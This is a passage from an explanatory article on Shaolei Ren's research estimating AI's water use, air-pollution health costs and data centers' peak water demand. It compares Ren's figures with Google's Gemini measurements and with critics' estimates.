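Mohammad A. Islam, who led the work on RECO, COOP and SpotDC, is now at the University of Texas at Arlington and still works with Ren. Their 2024 dataset of hourly water efficiency in US cities and states won e-Energy's Best Notes Paper Award, which is evidently the honor Ren received from that conference in 2024. Pengfei Li is an assistant professor at the Rochester Institute of Technology, and Luting Yang went to Walmart Labs. The project page also lists Zhihui Shao, Fangfang Yang and Jianyi Yang as group members but doesn't give their later jobs. Jianyi Yang co-wrote many of the machine learning papers.

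Ren and Wierman's recent joint papers also cover how to distribute AI's environmental impact fairly, AI's effects on health and, in 2026, data centers' peak water use. Ren led the 2026 study, according to Danelski, and wrote it with Wierman, Li and Yuelin Han, a doctoral student at Riverside.

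## Estimates of AI's water use and health costs from public data

In his Florida papers, Ren studied when and where a data center should run its jobs. His 2023 paper *Making AI Less "Thirsty"*, which made him widely known, took up the simpler question of how much water an AI model uses. Companies did not disclose that figure, so Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) estimated it from numbers published for other reasons. Ren was the corresponding author. *Communications of the ACM* published the paper in July 2025, and the figures below come from the fuller manuscript, which the team revised that year.

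### From kilowatt-hours to liters

The team reused the water formula from the WACE scheduler, without its term for a data center's own renewable power. For GPT-3's training, the team took the server energy from a 2021 estimate of 1.287 million kilowatt-hours. OpenAI trained the model in Microsoft's data centers, so the team used Microsoft's published US averages, an overhead factor of 1.17 and an on-site water rate of 0.55 liters per kilowatt-hour. The off-site rate, 3.14 liters per kilowatt-hour, is a national average from the World Resources Institute.

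Multiplying 1.287 million kWh by 0.55 liters per kWh gives about 708,000 liters of water evaporated on site, which the abstract rounds to 700,000. Power plants add another 4.7 million liters, for a total of 5.4 million. The team left out the water used to make chips and servers because too little data exists.

For a single response, Li and colleagues assumed 4 watt-hours. OpenAI's researchers had written that GPT-3 needs about 0.4 kWh to produce 100 pages of text. Li and colleagues took one page's share of that as the energy for a medium-sized request, with up to 800 words of input and 150 to 300 words of output. At US average rates, such a request consumes 16.9 milliliters, so half a liter covers about 30 responses. The paper's best-known line, half a liter for "roughly 10-50 medium-length responses", allows for differences between locations:

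| Location | Training, on-site (million liters) | Training, total (million liters) | One response, on-site (mL) | One response, total (mL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US average | 0.71 | 5.4 | 2.2 | 16.9 |
| Arizona | 2.10 | 9.6 | 6.5 | 29.9 |
| Texas | 0.32 | 2.4 | 1.0 | 7.6 |
| Virginia | 0.18 | 3.7 | 0.6 | 11.4 |
| Washington | 1.22 | 15.3 | 3.8 | 47.5 |
| Ireland | 0.03 | 2.3 | 0.1 | 7.1 |

In Ireland, half a liter of water would cover 70 responses. The location of GPT-3's training is not public, so the 700,000-liter figure estimates how much water would have evaporated if the model had been trained at an average Microsoft site in the United States. The estimate is 180,000 liters for Virginia and 2.1 million for Arizona.

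Off-site water makes up 87% of the US average of 16.9 milliliters for a response, and much of it depends on how hydropower's water use is counted. In *Estimating data center water use*, a review of 31 studies, Eric Masanet (2026) points out that the World Resources Institute attributes all evaporation from a reservoir to electricity, including water that would have evaporated without the dam and evaporation from reservoirs that also serve irrigation or flood control. Depending on these choices, the rate for US hydropower can be 84 or 4.3 liters per kilowatt-hour. The lowest national average that Masanet found for US electricity, 1.11 liters per kilowatt-hour, excludes hydropower. With that rate, the average for a response would fall to about 7.4 milliliters. With the 4.35 liters per kilowatt-hour that Li and colleagues cite from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, it would rise to 22.6.

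The paper projects that AI will withdraw 4.2 to 6.6 billion cubic meters of water worldwide in 2027, four to six times what Denmark withdraws in a year. The projection is based on another researcher's forecast that AI will use 85 to 134 terawatt-hours of electricity that year. Power plants account for about 98% of the withdrawal, and they return most of that water. Projected consumption, the water that is not returned, is 0.38 to 0.60 billion cubic meters, about a tenth of the withdrawal. The abstract gives only the withdrawal figure.

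### Google's five drops

In August 2025 Google published measurements for its AI assistant, Gemini, in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The median text prompt in May 2025 used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity and 0.26 milliliters of water, or about five drops. The electricity figure includes the machines that serve Gemini, idle machines kept ready for busy periods, and the building's overhead. The water figure covers only on-site cooling, and the study excludes training.

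Ren's US average is 65 times as high as Google's figure. The table below compares the two on the same basis. Google's server energy is 0.24 divided by its overhead factor of about 1.1, and its off-site water is calculated at the rate Li and colleagues used.

| | GPT-3 response (Li and colleagues) | Median Gemini text prompt (Elsworth and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Server energy | 4 Wh | about 0.22 Wh |
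| On-site water per kWh of server energy | 0.55 liters | about 1.2 liters |
| On-site water | 2.2 mL | 0.26 mL |
| Off-site water | 14.7 mL | not reported; about 0.75 mL |
| Total | 16.9 mL | about 1.0 mL |

When both figures include off-site water, the gap shrinks from 65-fold to 17-fold. The remaining gap comes from energy use, because a Gemini prompt takes roughly one-eighteenth of the energy that Li and colleagues assumed for GPT-3, although Google's cooling uses about twice as much water per kilowatt-hour as Microsoft's average.

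Public data don't show exactly how much of that energy gap comes from the model, the year or the type of prompt, but the year probably matters a great deal. Elsworth and colleagues report that the energy for a median Gemini prompt fell 33-fold in twelve months, which implies that it was about 8 watt-hours in 2024, twice the 2023 assumption for GPT-3. They also cite a measurement of 4 watt-hours per prompt for BLOOM, an open model of about GPT-3's size, though the researchers ran its prompts one at a time, which wastes energy. So 4 watt-hours was a reasonable figure for a large model of that period, but it is a poor estimate for a chatbot in 2025.

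The prompts also differ, since Li and colleagues specified a fairly long exchange, while Google reports the median across all its users' prompts. Very long requests are a small share of prompts, so they barely affect the median, but they may account for much of the total energy.

Ren told The Verge that Google was "just hiding the critical information," by which he meant the water needed to generate electricity, according to The Hans India's *Google Defends Gemini AI's Efficiency, Claims Minimal Power and Water Use*. He also called it misleading to compare Google's on-site figure with his own, which includes off-site water. He was right, since Elsworth and colleagues list his estimate as 10 to 50 milliliters per prompt without mentioning that most of it is off site. But "hiding" is too strong, because they define their water figure near the start of the paper as water for cooling.

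### Objections to the per-response figures

The sharpest criticism, from Andy Masley, is that numbers this small get attention they don't deserve. In *An example of what I consider a misleading article about AI*, he criticized The Verge for reporting that Google had left out off-site water without telling readers how much. He calculated 1.62 milliliters per prompt, about 32 drops, or a millionth of the 1,600 liters that an average American's food, energy and household use consume in a day. Masley accepts Ren's point about the unfair comparison, but notes that the complete figure is only a tenth of Ren's US average.

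Masley rounded Google's energy figure up from 0.24 to 0.3 watt-hours. Using 0.24 would lower the total to 1.3 milliliters and slightly strengthen the argument, which is hard to rebut when applied to one person deciding whether to use a chatbot. Even a billion such prompts a day would consume only about 0.4 million gallons on and off site, and a single large data center can draw more than that on a hot day.

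Ren's case has always been about more than the individual user. Li and colleagues expected water use per request to fall as models became more efficient, but total use to keep rising with demand. They wanted AI developers to publish water figures alongside the carbon figures they already report, and data center operators to include off-site water as standard practice. Ren returned to the subject for a general audience in September 2025, a few weeks after Google's paper, in the *IEEE Spectrum* article with Amy Luers of Microsoft, "The Real Story on AI's Water Use—and How to Tackle It". Masanet cites the article for the point that off-site water usually makes up most of the total.

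A different objection is that liters alone are a poor measure of harm. Wu, Hua and Ding (2025), in *Not All Water Consumption Is Equal*, count Ren's paper among those that measure volume and ignore local scarcity. They ran three open language models on a server, measured the energy per request, and calculated the water each model would use at Microsoft's various locations. They multiplied the result by a measure of local water stress, the ratio of demand to supply.

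This changed the ranking of locations. Texas needed the least water per kilowatt-hour, but Iowa had the lowest water stress. A request served in Quincy, Washington, had more than 1,000 times the adjusted impact of one served in the least stressed places. Arizona's adjusted impact was lower than Wyoming's from January to March but much higher from April to June. The method also has a flaw, because it applies the data center's local stress level to off-site water even though the power plants may be in another river basin. Still, the basic criticism is sound, and Ren's later work with Talukder and colleagues weights each liter by scarcity.

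### Air pollution and its unequal burden

Generating electricity also pollutes the air. *The Unpaid Toll*, a 2024 preprint by Ren, Wierman and three co-authors, estimates the public health cost of AI's share of that pollution. It models emissions of fine particles and other pollutants from chip manufacturing through data center operation, and puts a dollar value on the resulting harm. According to the summary on Ren's web page, the health costs of US data centers could exceed 20 billion dollars a year by 2030, twice the cost of pollution from the country's coal-based steelmaking. The cost per household in the worst-affected communities, many of them poor, could be 200 times the cost in less affected ones.

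The 20 billion figure is the top of a range, and it depends on a long chain of estimates. The first, US data center electricity use in 2030, is already uncertain, as Masanet cites nine projections that run from 235 to more than 1,000 terawatt-hours. The later estimates cover the mix of power plants, where the pollution travels, how it affects the people who breathe it, and the monetary value assigned to an early death.

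According to the paper, training an AI model as large as Meta's Llama 3.1 can produce as much air pollution as 10,000 round trips by car between Los Angeles and New York. Equal amounts of pollution may not cause equal harm, because the harm depends on how many people are nearby, and car exhaust on a city street reaches people differently from smoke from a tall stack.

In November 2025, Ren and two co-authors applied this kind of analysis to California in a report for Next 10, a San Francisco nonprofit. They found that the health costs of the state's data centers tripled between 2019 and 2023. This ratio is easier to trust than a dollar total because some errors, such as a wrong dollar value for an early death, affect both years equally and cancel out.

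Ren and Wierman have also worked on spreading AI's environmental burden more fairly across regions. A company that sends each request to the cheapest or cleanest data center may repeatedly burden the same region. In a 2024 paper, they and two co-authors designed a routing method that prioritizes limiting the carbon and water impact on the worst-affected region. They simulated ten data centers serving a large language model and found that their method considerably reduced the differences between regions, while existing methods could widen them.

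### The hottest day of the year

Annual totals also don't show peak demand, which matters because water utilities have to build for the day of highest use. Data centers that cool by evaporation need most of their water in hot weather. In *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (2026), Han, Li and colleagues, including Ren and Wierman, measure the peak with the peaking factor, the highest daily water use divided by the average. A data center that averages 0.2 million gallons a day with a peaking factor of 6 needs 1.2 million gallons on its peak day. The utility must have enough pipes, pumps and treatment capacity to supply that amount, even if most of that capacity sits idle for much of the year.

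Han and colleagues found that the ratio of peak to average water use often reaches 6 and sometimes exceeds 10. The ratio can rise even as a site becomes more efficient, because saving water on mild days lowers the average but not the peak.

The researchers projected national demand using 2024 sustainability reports from five large technology companies and seven colocation providers. The reports cover about 86% of the computing load at the largest companies' own data centers but only 22% in colocation. Operators rarely disclose their peak use, so they set the peaking factors from government records, utility data and planning documents.

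| Scenario | New daily capacity needed, 2024–2030 (million gallons) | Value of that capacity (billion dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Water use per unit of computing energy stays at its 2024 level | 697–1,451 | 7–58 |
| It falls by 10% a year | 227–604 | 2–24 |

New York City's average supply is about 1,000 million gallons a day. The comparison is between a peak and an average, so it doesn't mean that data centers would use as much water as the city. In the first scenario, US data centers would withdraw 80 to 150 billion gallons in 2030, an average of 220 to 410 million a day. Han and colleagues call such annual totals "relatively modest", at 0.6 to 1.1% of all withdrawals by public water systems. Data centers' share of consumption is higher, at 4 to 7%, because they evaporate about three-quarters of the water they take, while other customers evaporate only about an eighth.

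The national total adds up local peaks that may fall on different days. This is a sensible way to measure how much capacity must be built, since a town can't use a distant town's spare capacity. The local cases are more informative. One developer asked for 1.2 million gallons a day from a Wisconsin town that had less than 2 million to spare, and the upgrades cost the developer over 100 million dollars. In Indiana, a data center may be unable to run at full capacity until 2031, when its allotment of 8 million gallons a day becomes available.

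Whether the first scenario is realistic depends largely on cooling technology. Masanet expects that new liquid-cooled AI servers, which tolerate warmer coolant, could make efficient dry cooling possible in many climates. Data centers can also fill storage tanks in advance and draw on them during the hottest hours. Han and colleagues answer the point about dry cooling with the Indiana site, which uses closed-loop liquid cooling for its servers but still has 8 million gallons a day reserved to remove heat on the hottest days. One site doesn't settle the question, but it shows that a data center with closed-loop cooling can still need water.

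Avoiding water also puts a heavier load on the grid in summer, a drawback Ren described to Vermont's legislators. According to company disclosures cited in the paper, cooling with water reduces electricity use by 25 to 35%. Neither the paper nor his Vermont slides argue for or against building data centers. The paper recommends that operators report peak use, help pay for local infrastructure, coordinate water and power planning, and become "Pipe Neutral", so that host towns keep their limited spare capacity for other development.

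### Working from partial disclosure

All of these studies fill gaps in company reporting with assumptions, and the choice of assumptions can greatly change the results. Masanet calculated US data centers' water consumption in 2030 in two ways, using values from published studies, and the higher result was 24 times the lower. Different electricity forecasts account for only a factor of two. The rest comes from the water rates and the overhead factor, the same kinds of input that Ren's formula needs.

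Masanet also scored the 31 studies from 1 to 3 on a list of good practices, except those that estimate only the water used per query. Three of the studies are Ren's. A simple average of the marks gives 2.6 for *Small Bottle, Big Pipe*, 2.4 for the global projection in *Making AI Less "Thirsty"* and 1.8 for the water estimates in the Next 10 report, compared with about 1.8 for the whole field. The first two received top marks for stating their data and calculations clearly enough for others to repeat the work. *Making AI Less "Thirsty"* got the lowest mark for explaining its treatment of hydropower, and the Next 10 report got the lowest mark for its treatment of uncertainty. Masanet did not assess the health estimates.

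These estimates are most useful for comparisons that hold across a wide range of assumptions. For example, off-site water use exceeds on-site water use for GPT-3 at every Microsoft location that Li and colleagues examined. The estimates are much less reliable for what a particular model or building used, because an average rate can be far from the local one. Better disclosure, which Ren has asked for since 2023, would help but would not end the need for estimates. By one count that Masanet cites, ordinary companies own about 13,000 midsize data centers in the United States, and many of these companies may never publish their water use.
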